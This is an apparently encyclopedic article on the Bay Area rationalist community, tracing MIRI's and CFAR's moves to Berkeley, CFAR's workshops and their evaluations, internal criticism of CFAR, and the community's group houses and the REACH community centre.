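# Berkeley and the Bay Area rationalist community: CFAR, shared houses and meeting places

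## Who are the rationalists, and why did they gather in Berkeley?

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who met through the website LessWrong and a few related blogs. Members try to find and correct mistakes in their own reasoning. Many also believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, which they call an existential risk. Most take part only online, but by 2020 several hundred lived in or near Berkeley, California, a university city across the bay from San Francisco. Two small nonprofits there gave them a reason to come: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops.

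The name "rationalist" can mislead people who have studied philosophy. Slow Boring, a politics newsletter, recounts that its writer had read the early modern rationalists at college and at first found the present-day ones intensely confusing, because their ideas are so unlike those of Descartes and his successors. The newer kind borrow more from computer science and statistics. In *A map of Bay Area memespace*, Julia Galef (2013), one of CFAR's founders, described two building blocks of their thinking. One is the habit of treating a decision as an optimisation problem, with an outcome to maximise and constraints to respect. The other is Bayesian inference, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift the probability a person gives to a belief.

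### Essays written to find programmers

Concern about AI predated the rationalist community. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until January 2013. Its first mission was to build a "Friendly" AI, one that would improve itself and still treat people well. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an independent chronology, Yudkowsky told a mailing list in April 2003 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality.

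That plan presumably turned into the Sequences, the long series of essays that most rationalists treat as their common reading. Yudkowsky wrote much of the series on Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. In February 2009 he used those posts to seed a new group blog and forum, LessWrong, and he finished the series that April. The institute called the site a key venue for recruitment. In 2010 Yudkowsky began a Harry Potter fan fiction whose hero reasons like a LessWrong reader, and several of MIRI's larger donors first came across the institute through it.

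People who came for essays on bias soon met an argument about AI. Yudkowsky had once expected a superintelligent machine to follow human morality without being made to, but he gave up that belief between 2000 and 2003. If he was right to give it up, someone has to get the machine's goals right before it becomes too powerful to correct, and everyone alive has a stake in the result. In an interview on the blog xuenay, one reader, a physics graduate student named Mike, described hearing this argument in person. The day after he went to a LessWrong meetup in Santa Barbara, Anna Salamon of the institute argued that with billions of lives at risk, one chance in a thousand of changing the outcome is worth as much as saving millions of people for certain. Mike asked for a leave of absence and moved into the institute's house for the summer, then stayed on.

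This kind of arithmetic can justify almost anything, because a large enough stake outweighs any improbability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised this objection when he interviewed institute staff in February 2011. Karnofsky (2011) accepted that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but doubted that this team could do much about it. He said that giving money on an infinitesimal chance of success would be a "Pascal's Mugging", a name taken from a thought experiment in which a stranger gets cash by promising an astronomical payoff. The staff agreed and said that their case did not rest on tiny odds. One in a thousand is not infinitesimal, but Mike's account gives no basis for that figure.

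Karnofsky came to this from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Its members already compared charities by lives saved per dollar, so they could easily follow an argument in expected lives, whether or not they accepted it. Galef called the movement a close cousin of the rationalists and counted MIRI as an older member of its far-future wing. But the overlap had limits, and in May 2012 Karnofsky published a long post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI to donors.

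### The organisations arrive

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area in February 2005. LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*, a wiki page on the community's local history, quotes the institute's announcement that it had "moved to Silicon Valley". The staff expected to stay in better contact with donors there and to find new team members and collaborators. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, matched $100,000 of gifts in a fundraiser that began that December. In the year before Karnofsky's interview, he gave $250,000, between a third and a half of the institute's total income of $500,000 to $700,000.

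For more than five years the institute stayed in Silicon Valley, at the southern end of the bay, about an hour's drive from Berkeley. In the summer of 2009 it put fifteen LessWrong readers in a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards and a list of projects, as *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* describes. This became a standing programme that gave fellows room and board, and a few of them $1,500 a month as well.

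In November 2010 Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, invited readers of *Bye Bye Benton* (2010) to a last party at the Santa Clara house, because the institute was moving the fellows to a "larger and more permanent location in Berkeley". He did not explain why it chose Berkeley. The fellows were in temporary quarters around the turn of the year, according to a reply to a would-be visitor in the LessWrong thread *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*. By November 2012 the institute was holding a mathematics workshop at what the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) called "our headquarters in Berkeley".

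The first documented reasons are for the next move, which was a short one. At the end of June 2013, MIRI and CFAR left a cramped office on the edge of the city and took a floor together downtown, half a block from a station on BART, the regional rail line, and two blocks from the University of California campus. MIRI (2013) expected the location to help it meet the university's professors and students, and noted that Berkeley ranked first in the world in mathematical logic. This mattered because MIRI had announced in April that it would cut back on public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. The university is therefore a well-documented reason for choosing the 2013 office, but it is weak evidence of what the staff were thinking in 2010, when their priorities were different.

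GiveWell moved to the Bay Area separately, choosing San Francisco. It decided during 2012 to leave New York and finished the move in February 2013. GiveWell listed the relocation among its major developments for the year, along with its growing partnership with Good Ventures, a new foundation that had given $2 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2012. The foundation's money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that they meant to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. It is a fair guess that GiveWell wanted to be near them. It is very unlikely that GiveWell moved to be near MIRI, since the move came nine months after Karnofsky's post criticizing MIRI.

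80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good, followed in 2016. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours told supporters in May that the trustees had approved the move and the team planned to be in the Bay Area by August and fully moved by October. Getting visas for everyone took until April 2017. The organisation moved back to the UK in 2019.

### Which explanations hold up

The institute chose the Bay Area for financial reasons, according to its staff at the time. The pull of people already there, often called a founder effect, explains much of what came after. Galef wrote that CFAR chose the region "simply because" MIRI was there and was acting as its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends its legal status to a new one. One of the people who revived LessWrong in the late 2010s had done the groundwork from Austin, Texas, before moving in October 2016 to work for MIRI,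 and said that only a job at that sort of organisation would have prompted the move. CFAR's workshops drew others. By May 2017 the concentration was noticeable enough that Ozy Brennan titled an essay "Why Do All The Rationalists Live In The Bay Area?"

Galef's map of the region's subcultures is the fullest attempt to explain the attraction by local culture. It covers about fifty years, with arrows joining each subculture to the ideas that define it, and Galef used it to place the rationalists among their neighbours. Startup founders test ideas quickly, which Galef thought a good remedy for the rationalist habit of planning too long. Hackers, in the old sense of passionate programmers, care little for credentials and like to build replacements for established institutions. Meditation, a legacy of the 1960s counterculture, trains people to step back from a thought before believing it. People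 in the region also expect the newly rich to do some good with their money, which puts entrepreneurs in touch with the groups they fund.

Galef drew the map a year and a half after CFAR had picked its home, and presented the good fit as a pleasant surprise, so at most the map helps explain why people stayed. It also doesn't compare the Bay Area with anywhere else. One commenter who knew Boston thought the two regions were more like each other than either was like most of the country. If that is right, the same culture could have supported a community in Massachusetts.

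The tradition of communal living is an even weaker explanation. A commenter on the map suggested that "intentional community", people choosing to live together around shared ideals, was a local influence on startups and hackers and, to a lesser degree, on rationalists, and Galef liked the suggestion. But the institute's fellows were already sharing a house in suburban Santa Clara before anyone moved to Berkeley. They may have found it easier to continue in a city used to such households, but nobody has shown that they moved there for that reason.

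The idea that cheaper housing than in San Francisco drew rationalists to Berkeley is also conjecture. Rent would matter to a programme that feeds and houses its fellows, but Murray mentioned only size and permanence. Any cost advantage Berkeley had in 2010 did not last, and ten years later MIRI cited the region's housing crisis as a reason to leave. There is better evidence that technology jobs mattered, mostly as a reason to stay. When MIRI considered leaving, a commenter who worked at Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder in 2020, warned in a personal capacity that people with working partners would be the most likely to turn down a job in a small town, because both partners would need work in the same place.

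### Berkeley, San Francisco and everyone else

The separate arrivals left organisations roughly divided between the two sides of the bay. Berkeley got the rationalist organisations and, later, most of the groups doing technical research on AI safety. San Francisco got GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of it, along with the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Effective altruists in San Francisco have tended to be professionals with a wider range of causes, and fewer of them are rationalists. Many people move between the two cities, which are about 45 minutes apart.

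The best figures on where rationalists live come from *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), by a community member who writes as mingyuan. Mingyuan counted about 30 rationalist group houses, homes shared by unrelated adults, in Berkeley and about 8 in San Francisco. At five people per house, that makes 190 people, and if half the community lives in such houses, the total is about 380. Mingyuan rounded this up to at least 400 before the pandemic and thought even that was probably low, because nearly 300 people had bought tickets for the community's 2019 winter solstice celebration. Both assumptions are guesses, not survey results. Even twice that number would be a small part of LessWrong's readership. New York, Boston, Seattle and Prague also had groups, and CFAR was running several workshops a year in Prague.

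People disagree about how much those other places depended on Berkeley. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suspected that the wider community would basically not exist without the Berkeley hub. Mingyuan was less sure, since local groups might have grown stronger if their most active members had not kept moving to Berkeley. The person from Austin who revived LessWrong saw a trade-off between having every organisation in one place, which helps the work, and having a healthy group near every major university, which helps recruitment.

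### MIRI looks for the exit

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, MIRI moved much of its staff out of Berkeley to quieter, fairly rural places, where researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), many of them found the benefits surprisingly large, with quicker feedback and more willingness to drop a failing idea. MIRI had just dropped the research programme it began in 2017, which had "largely failed". The staff had been considering leaving the Bay Area for several years because of housing and other failures of local government, the drawbacks of the local culture and the danger that things might suddenly get much worse.

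Members outside MIRI were also debating whether to leave the Bay Area, a discussion mingyuan had opened that September with *The rationalist community's location problem*. Mingyuan worked for MIRI and disliked living in the Bay Area, but favoured staying. MIRI was then mainly considering a move to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire. When mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could think of five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire. Mingyuan preferred Boston if the community had to leave California, and Oxford if it had to leave the country.

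By May 2021, Rob Bensinger (2021) had announced in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that MIRI was moving away "with high probability" and had asked readers for advice. The staff wanted a place where researchers could think unusually well, with at least 20 acres and ideally 50, in calm surroundings close to nature and within driving distance of a city. Few such properties were for sale. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had two favourites, near Bellingham in Washington State and Peekskill in New York. Bensinger thought MIRI was about equally likely to choose a campus of that kind or an ordinary office in a city such as Reno, Nevada.

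At the end of June the board member leading the search, Blake Borgeson, reported that MIRI would stay. Bellingham had come to seem isolated and dark in winter, and the area around Peekskill has some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the United States. The main reason was that MIRI no longer knew what it would be doing in two or five years and did not want to pay for a move based on a guess. None of the reasons Borgeson listed was an advantage of Berkeley. He also reported that MIRI would put less emphasis on its Berkeley base over the next year, and that some of the staff would live and work elsewhere.

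## What did CFAR teach, and did it work?

CFAR began as an attempt to help MIRI get its argument about AI across. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about the risk from AI and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to look for a solution. Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists a week-long trial camp at the end of May 2011 and a "Rationality Boot Camp" that ran from mid-June into August. The organisers incorporated in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation. They changed the name to the Center for Applied Rationality in July 2012, during a second summer of trial camps.

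Andrew Critch, in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, names the founders as himself, Salamon, Julia Galef and Michael Smith, who goes by Valentine. His account of their aims doesn't mention AI. It describes workshops on decision-making that draw on the psychology of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied the mistakes people predictably make. So from early on, CFAR aimed both to help people reason better, whatever they cared about, and to get more capable people working on AI risk. A teacher who is also looking for recruits has a reason to care more about some students than others, and this caused trouble later.

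### A workshop and its techniques

CFAR's standard course, the mainline workshop, is a residential retreat of four and a half days. Salamon wrote in CFAR's long fundraising post *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) that a workshop usually has about 25 guests and 12 staff and volunteers. Guests arrive on a Wednesday evening and usually share bedrooms. They spend much of the day in small classes, practising techniques in pairs on problems from their own lives, and keep talking over meals and into the evening. The price was $3,900 from 2012 to 2020. In those years CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more, with a total attendance of about 1,900, including repeat visits.

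Several of the techniques are simple. A trigger-action plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties something a person wants to do to a specific event that will remind them to do it. "Inner simulator" is CFAR's name for the mind's ability to picture what will happen next. People use it to find out what they really expect, which may differ from what they say they expect.

Suppose someone keeps forgetting to claim their work expenses. Resolving to be better about receipts doesn't give them a specific time to act, so they choose a trigger, sitting down on the train home on Friday, and an action, photographing the week's receipts. Then they imagine that a month has passed and the receipts are still in a drawer, and ask themselves how surprised they are. They aren't surprised at all, because the Friday train is usually too crowded to get a seat. So they change the trigger to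 filling the kettle on Saturday morning, and put a jar for receipts beside the kettle. When they imagine the new plan failing, the only likely cause is a weekend away, which they accept. They stop revising the plan and rehearse it in their head a few times.

Double crux is a technique for working through disagreements. A crux is a belief that, if proved wrong, would change someone's mind about the main question. Two flatmates who disagree about buying a car may find that both their views depend on how often they would drive it. They can then count the trips they made last month. Other classes teach people to list the goals behind a habit and look for a better way to meet each one, or to set a timer for five minutes and try to solve a problem they had assumed was impossible.

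People can learn most of this without going on a retreat. *Retrospective on Teaching Rationality Workshops* is by an organiser who attended a retreat, then taught some of the core classes to an effective altruism group in Cambridge over a series of afternoons, and thought the classes had lasting value. CFAR also believes that something harder to teach happens at the retreats. Salamon wrote in CFAR's to-do list for its workshops that people seem to "wake up" a bit and notice that they could change things they had taken for granted. But guests and staff find it hard to describe how this happens, and CFAR doesn't know whether the rationality exercises are the main cause.

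### What changed after a year

CFAR ran a randomised trial in 2012. It found gains in emotional stability and in self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can deal with problems. The trial had few participants and many outcome measures, which makes false positives more likely. One member of the control group later complained that CFAR hadn't reported the data.

The main evidence comes from *2015 Longitudinal Study*, a larger study without a control group. Dan Keys, who worked for CFAR, surveyed people about a week before their workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. They had attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, and their average age was just under 27. Keys chose a bigger sample over a control group, which would have required making people who wanted to attend wait a year.

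Thirteen of the 24 measures improved by a statistically significant amount. Keys reported the changes in standard deviations. A change of 0.3 would move an average person from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

| Measure | Change after about a year |
|---|---|
| Planning projects and finishing them | 0.45 |
| Feeling that emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 |
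| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) |

Almost all of these are self-reports. Keys advised readers to put less weight on the answers about planning for obstacles and about emotions, which showed the two largest effects in the study, because the workshop itself teaches people which answers are desirable.

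The study has very little evidence on whether anyone reasoned better. Of those who took one logic puzzle before the workshop, 34% solved it, compared with 43% of those who took it afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keys also tested for three well-known biases, but the tests didn't detect them in the group as a whole, so they couldn't show an improvement.

Keys made a fair attempt to rule out other explanations. People who gained nothing might have ignored the second survey, so CFAR followed up with non-respondents from the last two workshops, raising the response rate for those workshops from 77% to 88%. The average gain in those workshops was the same as in the whole sample. People who answered after a longer gap hadn't improved more than people who answered sooner, which is some evidence against their having improved steadily regardless of the workshop.

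People may also sign up when life is going badly and then recover on their own, which was harder to rule out. Keys asked five CFAR staff whether guests tended to arrive at a high or a low point, and on average they guessed slightly high, but these guesses are limited evidence. The study is decent evidence that many guests felt better about their work a year later, and weaker evidence that the workshop was the reason.

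### Moving to the Bay Area and "expected impact"

Two years later CFAR asked instead whether its alumni were doing more good in the world. Keys led this evaluation too, according to an end-of-year newsletter (CFAR, 2017). The staff surveyed the alumni and read each reply to decide whether the person was on a high-impact path, whether it was much better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. The *2017 Impact Report* (CFAR, 2017) used the term "increase in expected impact" for anyone who met all three conditions. The staff counted 159 such people among 894 alumni, about half of whom hadn't answered the survey.

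Of the people with an increase, 29% said that they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the other respondents. CFAR warned against concluding from this that moving to Berkeley made people more effective. People who are already excited about rationality and effective altruism are more likely both to move and to end up in the kind of work CFAR valued.

The comparison is also partly circular. To be in the 29%, a person had to say that CFAR had caused their move, and to count as a success, they had to convince the staff that CFAR had changed their path. Anyone strongly influenced by CFAR was therefore more likely to meet both conditions. The successes included 15 people who had worked at or with MIRI and 13 who had worked with CFAR or its summer programmes for teenagers, so someone who moved to Berkeley to join CFAR could count as evidence of its impact. The figures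 show that CFAR brought people to the Bay Area, but they don't show that living there benefited those people or the world.

CFAR also interviewed some of its most promising alumni and wrote profiles of 22 of them. Twelve worked on AI safety, and all twelve had known about the subject before their first workshop. For eight it was already a major focus. CFAR kept the profiles private but illustrated them with a shorter case study from a year earlier, about Benya Fallenstein, who had collaborated with MIRI while studying in Vienna but felt unable to leave a PhD programme to work there. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, Fallenstein worked out with a CFAR staff member which parts of leaving felt so bad, found that they were fixable, and took the job. In cases like this CFAR seems to have helped people act on an interest they already had. MIRI gained a lead researcher, which matters if its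 work was valuable, but one chosen case can't show how often this happened.

### The turn to AI safety

In December 2016 CFAR announced a new focus on AI safety, comparing the change to the reorganisation that had brought order to MIRI a few years earlier. CFAR had been moving this way since at least July 2015, when it ran the three-week MIRI Summer Fellows programme. A year later, Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016) described CFAR as particularly interested in bringing more people into work on AI risk. Galef stepped down as president around the end of 2016 to start a separate project on helping decision-makers, and Salamon took over.

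In February 2018 CFAR and MIRI began running workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, with eight that year and many more in 2019. The workshops were openly part of MIRI's hiring, but about a quarter of the content was Circling, a practice in which people sit together and talk about what they are feeling at that moment. One former staff member recalled that it could feel callous to spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly in a meeting that they hadn't made the cut. The same person thought the staff had handled this well, and knew of no participant whom the staff had exploited or mistreated. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a question session on LessWrong, CFAR's staff said they did a lot of recruiting for AI research but wouldn't be happy doing only that.

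Open Philanthropy was also paying in large part for recruiting. In 2016 it gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, including $120,000 for a European summer programme for gifted teenagers. *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* described CFAR's management and operations as below the standards Open Philanthropy normally expected. The funder had seen only limited improvement in the previous two years, with the possible exception of the Summer Fellows programme, which had found staff for MIRI. When Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2018, with $1,000,000 over two years, it was mainly interested in workshops that connected people with effective altruism and might lead them to more useful careers, which a workshop could do without making anyone a better reasoner.

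In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a further $375,000. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* calls this an exit grant, enough for about a year of operations. CFAR was already short of money, partly because it had skipped its 2018 fundraiser after mishandling a misconduct complaint. Its next fundraiser raised about $226,000, compared with $760,000 in 2017. Then the pandemic stopped residential workshops, and in June 2020 CFAR announced a sabbatical. That October, when MIRI was considering leaving the Bay Area, a CFAR instructor said CFAR mostly felt the same way. It ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022 but otherwise stayed fairly quiet until 2025.

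### What Salamon thinks went wrong

Besides money and the pandemic, another reason for the pause was that Salamon had changed her mind about how CFAR worked, which she tried to explain in a series of posts in late December 2025 (CFAR 2025). She wrote that she had been scared about AI all the time. At workshops she was most interested in guests who might do good AI safety work, give money or spread the community's ideas. She was too tired to take much interest in people with other skills, and she thought she and other leaders had passed this narrow focus on to the alumni. Many guests had come to be made more rational so that they could do more good, and the staff often wanted them there for the same reason. Salamon now objects to this as doing something "to" people without listening to them in return.

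Salamon also thought the instructors had claimed more authority than they had earned. Guests got used to letting other people tell them what strange things to do with their minds, on the promise of some distant benefit in reducing AI risk. Salamon worries that this made it easier for some of them to get involved in cults later, and wrote that she was speaking from experience. The staff suffered too. Many worked more than 60 hours a week, and some used CFAR's techniques on colleagues to get them to push themselves harder. Salamon found criticism hard to take because she feared that even a small group of public critics would destroy morale, and she sometimes withheld information so that outsiders couldn't find fault with CFAR's plans.

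Salamon is a good witness to her own motives and to the hours people worked, and her admissions about them don't flatter her. Her claims about the effects on guests are more speculative. For example, she suspected that the old workshops had made it harder for people to exercise regularly or learn slowly from textbooks, but two alumni replied that they had kept up or increased their exercise, with some help from CFAR's techniques. CFAR has no data that would settle the matter.

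An earlier post, Salamon's *Comment reply*, gives a different reason why CFAR never developed a powerful art of rationality. Instructors can easily learn what students respond to, and they are immediately rewarded for it. Finding out whether a technique makes anyone think better is slower and much less rewarding.

A commenter who knew CFAR's European workshops suggested that Berkeley had made this worse. The commenter argued that a group needs quick and reliable feedback from the world to teach rationality well, and that research on existential risk from AI provides even less of it than teaching does. The commenter also described the Bay Area as the best place in the world for spreading ideas and raising money through persuasion, which would make it a place that badly needs rationality training but a poor place to invent it. The idea is plausible, and another commenter agreed that the effect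 was large. But nobody in the exchange compared the results of the Prague and Californian workshops, which would be the obvious first test. Most of the incentives Salamon described came from CFAR's donors and its fear about AI, and CFAR could have had both in another city.

### Duncan Sabien's objection

Some former colleagues opposed restarting the workshops. The strongest public objection came from Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019, ran its curriculum for much of that time and wrote its handbook. In the comments on CFAR's 2025 restart announcement, Sabien said he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He said he had seen some staff put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, often without telling them, and that several of those staff were still involved. Sabien thought this had caused no problem for at least 95% of participants. If that is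 about right, it could still have caused problems for as many as 90 or so people over the years.

Sabien declined to give details, to avoid damaging relationships in the community. One reader objected that this left CFAR with an accusation it could never answer. Salamon denied that she or her colleagues had neglected their duty of care, and said that she had generally told participants when she was trying to recruit them. She thought the mistakes concerned how groups come to share beliefs. She accepted that some people had probably suffered subtle damage to their skills or outlook, and that she had harmed a few, mostly outside the standard workshops, by probing their minds in ways they couldn't handle.

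Another commenter, Tsvi, had found CFAR very helpful but thought it had fairly often damaged people's thinking, because it didn't let newcomers shape the group's story about itself. Salamon largely agreed, and said the difficulty of fixing this was one reason the restart had taken five years.

Without examples, outsiders can't tell whether Sabien and Salamon disagree about what happened or about what CFAR owed its guests. Sabien's warning still deserves weight, because he worked with much of the current staff and had little to gain by giving it. CFAR advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first.

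### The workshops since 2025

CFAR now calls itself "A Center for Applied Rationality", to avoid suggesting that it is the only one. It held a workshop in California in November 2025 and another near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. About two thirds of the material is from the old curriculum. The instructors all work very part-time. CFAR no longer presents the workshops as a way to help with AI risk. Guests pay between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on income. Adjusted for inflation, the top price is a little below the $3,900 that CFAR charged in 2012.

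Salamon was relieved by how the November workshop went. The most popular activity was a three-and-a-half-hour session in which participants took turns working on a problem of their choice with a partner's help. Similar sessions had left many people feeling hurried or attacked, but this one felt friendly to Salamon. An instructor said it was much easier to like the participants now that he wasn't trying to sell them anything. These are the impressions of the people running the workshop, backed by exit surveys, and they are better evidence of the mood than of any lasting benefit.

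The workshop lost about $28,400. In December 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and wanted another $200,000 in donations to get comfortably through 2026. It planned four workshops for that year and expected to lose about $130,600 if they went like the November one. It could make a profit with 25 guests paying full price, so the losses depend on attendance and discounts. Salamon said she would rather close CFAR than go back to its old way of raising money.

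CFAR's main asset is a house in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, which it acquired in 2018 and also rents to other groups. CFAR expected to spend about $285,000 running the house in 2026 and to earn about $200,000 in rent. Selling it would pay for a few years of CFAR's operations, but the staff want to keep it.

CFAR no longer has an office in Berkeley or anywhere else. It scheduled its next workshop after Austin for 30 September to 4 October 2026, back in the San Francisco Bay Area. This was the second of four workshops planned for the year.

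## How did the community live and meet?

Much of the community's social life in Berkeley took place in its group houses. Rationalists usually chose housemates who were friends or people they knew through LessWrong, effective altruism or CFAR's workshops. Sharing a house made Bay Area rents easier to afford, and there was usually someone around to talk to.

### Living with friends

Around 2015 Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, listed the people she most wanted to live with and invited them to start a house, which became the Bailey. The residents had a dog, many whiteboards and an internal currency that Grace found confusing. They bought packaged meals in bulk, though sometimes one of them cooked something elaborate, and they often stopped work to eat together.

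Grace's ideal was a group of private homes around a shared space, with one person mowing everyone's lawn and one very good washing machine instead of five bad ones. By the summer of 2017, four rationalist houses were on Ward Street in Berkeley, and a landlord had several more to rent nearby. Grace invited readers of her blog to help turn the area into a rationalist neighbourhood. Scott Alexander, who wrote the popular blog Slate Star Codex, passed on the invitation but warned that the houses were not especially well maintained. Rent was about $5,500 a month for a five-bedroom house, $4,200 for four bedrooms and $3,100 for three, or between $1,030 and $1,100 per bedroom before bills.

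At least three group houses had children by late 2017, and housemates were expected to help the parents look after them. One couple moving into such a house expected to manage without day care while one of them worked full-time and the other part-time.

Event Horizon, another Berkeley house, was unusually open. It put up visitors and hosted community events, and some of the work on reviving LessWrong took place there. Few houses could stay this open. Ray Arnold, who had moved from New York, pointed out in *Thoughts on the REACH Patreon* (2018) that people who live in a house don't always feel like hosting travellers or meetups.

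People invited those they already knew and trusted, which made it hard for newcomers to get into the places where people made friends. Sarah Spikes, a software developer who had lived in Berkeley group houses since 2015, answered enquiries from new arrivals through a local website. In *Reflections on Berkeley REACH* (2018), she recalled telling them that most of the interesting conversations happened at private events, to which she couldn't invite them. She offered to meet them so that she could vouch for them, but they rarely accepted, and she generally never heard from them again.

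Spikes also wrote that many people already in the community, including her, felt lonely, depressed or anxious, and that people had discussed this publicly since at least 2014. Nobody seems to have measured how common it was. Arnold's comparison with New York suggests that having more members didn't help by itself. New York had about 30 active members and a weekly public meetup, with a talk or workshop for anyone too shy to start a conversation. Berkeley had around 300 active members and no good public meetup. Arnold thought this was because capable organisers had so much else to do in Berkeley. Someone who started a meetup there soon met people with more exciting projects, made friends and stopped running it. Organisers also earned less admiration for welcoming strangers than for work that could be described as saving the world.

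### Two complaints about Berkeley

In 2017 Arnold ran the Hufflepuff Unconference, a gathering about making the community kinder and easier to join. He named it after the house at Harry Potter's school known for loyalty and hard work. Spikes volunteered for a welcoming committee that came out of it. Several other ideas did not work out, partly because there was no convenient place to hold events.

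In *The Craft is Not The Community* (August 2017), Sarah Constantin asked what the community was for. She described its core value in practice as "unconditional tolerance of weirdos", and she wanted to live in a place like that. Her neighbours were friends, and members were planning to develop housing together and open a centre for children educated outside school. But she thought the community did badly at projects meant to achieve something in the wider world. Such projects, she argued, need standards and have to turn people away for incompetence, which a neighbourhood shouldn't do to its members. Constantin herself worked in drug development at a company unconnected to the rationalists, and she thought AI research should also recruit well beyond one social group.

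Others found the same picture alarming. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer from the New York group, worried in an essay that year on Berkeley's culture that the community had lost sight of its mission. Benjamin Hoffman, then living in Berkeley, replied that the essay described why he felt he had to leave. Mowshowitz still thought most members should try to fix the community before giving up on it. Constantin's answer seems more practical to me than it did to its critics, but it left out that many people had moved to Berkeley because they believed the friends and the mission went together.

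The second complaint came from other cities. In *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018), an organiser in Vancouver collected accounts of groups that had lost their best people to Berkeley. Melbourne lost a generation of leading members at about the same time. Seattle lost at least half a dozen people in under two years, some of them organisers, and its regular reading group stopped for more than a year. In Vancouver, where US immigration rules kept most people from moving, members came back from CFAR workshops excited, then became depressed that they couldn't have the same thing at home. Mowshowitz said the departures had made the New York group "outright collapse for years", and that Berkeley was actively destroying other communities.

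These are organisers' recollections, and none of the organisers counted how many people left or for what reasons. All four groups recovered. Effective altruism also drew members away from some of the groups without their having to move. One person who replied to the Vancouver organiser said that Berkeley also had a slump after CFAR workshops, and that the thriving community people imagined there existed only at the workshops.

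There was also a reasonable case for moving. The people who left Melbourne thought they could do more about existential risk in Berkeley, and if they were right, that could outweigh the harm to a local group. Defenders of the Bay Area conceded that it was a bad place to live in many ways, but said that an employer such as MIRI could attract top programmers there more easily than to a cheaper, less famous city. Starting again elsewhere was also difficult. A group that tried to build a rationalist community in Manchester, England, fell out over about £3,000 in rent and bills, though the housemates disputed the amount.

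Both complaints could be true. Some people left a city with a weekly public meetup for one where they had to know somebody to be invited anywhere. Hoffman argued in 2018 that anyone who recruits people to a community has a duty to help look after them once they arrive, and asked readers to support a community centre that Spikes had just opened.

### REACH

Spikes started a weekly effective altruism meetup in February 2018 at CFAR's office, where visitors had to get past a sometimes-locked gate, a locked door and a locked lift. She learned that the ground floor below Event Horizon was about to become available. It had once been the office of MIRI and CFAR, and later a café where rationalists held meetups. She rented it for March with $4,500 of her own money, spent about $1,000 more on furnishings and snacks, and called it the Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, or REACH.

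The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), where Spikes had worked until February, turned down her grant application in early April. CEA said her group had no track record and hadn't defined success clearly enough. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on existential risk, also turned her down, partly because REACH didn't yet have charitable status. Spikes paid April's rent herself and asked for monthly pledges online. In just over two weeks she had pledges of $2,500 a month. Together with one-off gifts and income from two guest rooms, this barely covered the rent.

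The place held three to six events a week. Effective altruism meetups drew between 10 and 25 people, and game days drew about 40. At least 100 people came to a launch party for the revived LessWrong, and the party spread upstairs into Event Horizon. On some days only Spikes and her volunteers were there. By May, visitors filled the guest rooms at least three quarters of the time.

In June 2018 REACH's landlord raised the rent to $6,000 and asked for a decision on a year's lease by 1 July. *Last chance to fund the Berkeley REACH* (2018), an appeal on LessWrong, raised monthly pledges to $5,000, and REACH signed a lease from August 2018 to 31 August 2019. One commenter wrote that they had now seen three much-loved community institutions in a few years raise enough money only when they were about to close. Donors give more when their gift might decide whether a place survives, but organisers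 find it hard to plan when money arrives only in an emergency.

The appeal also drew the most detailed criticism of REACH. A commenter named Jan said that visitors could already work at CFAR's office after waiting about a minute for someone to open the door. He suggested that travellers could ask for a couch on a web page, and that group houses could get some money for hosting them. He worried that newcomers would settle for an easy place to hang out and never reach the more private places where they would gain more. He also asked why a community of hundreds couldn't pay for the room if it really wanted one. Arnold replied that small inconveniences matter because people who have to ring a bell feel they are imposing, so they don't drop by. Paying someone $10 an hour to open CFAR's door all day would cost about $40,000 a year, and CFAR would still sometimes need its office for itself. Jan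 later visited again and liked the changes.

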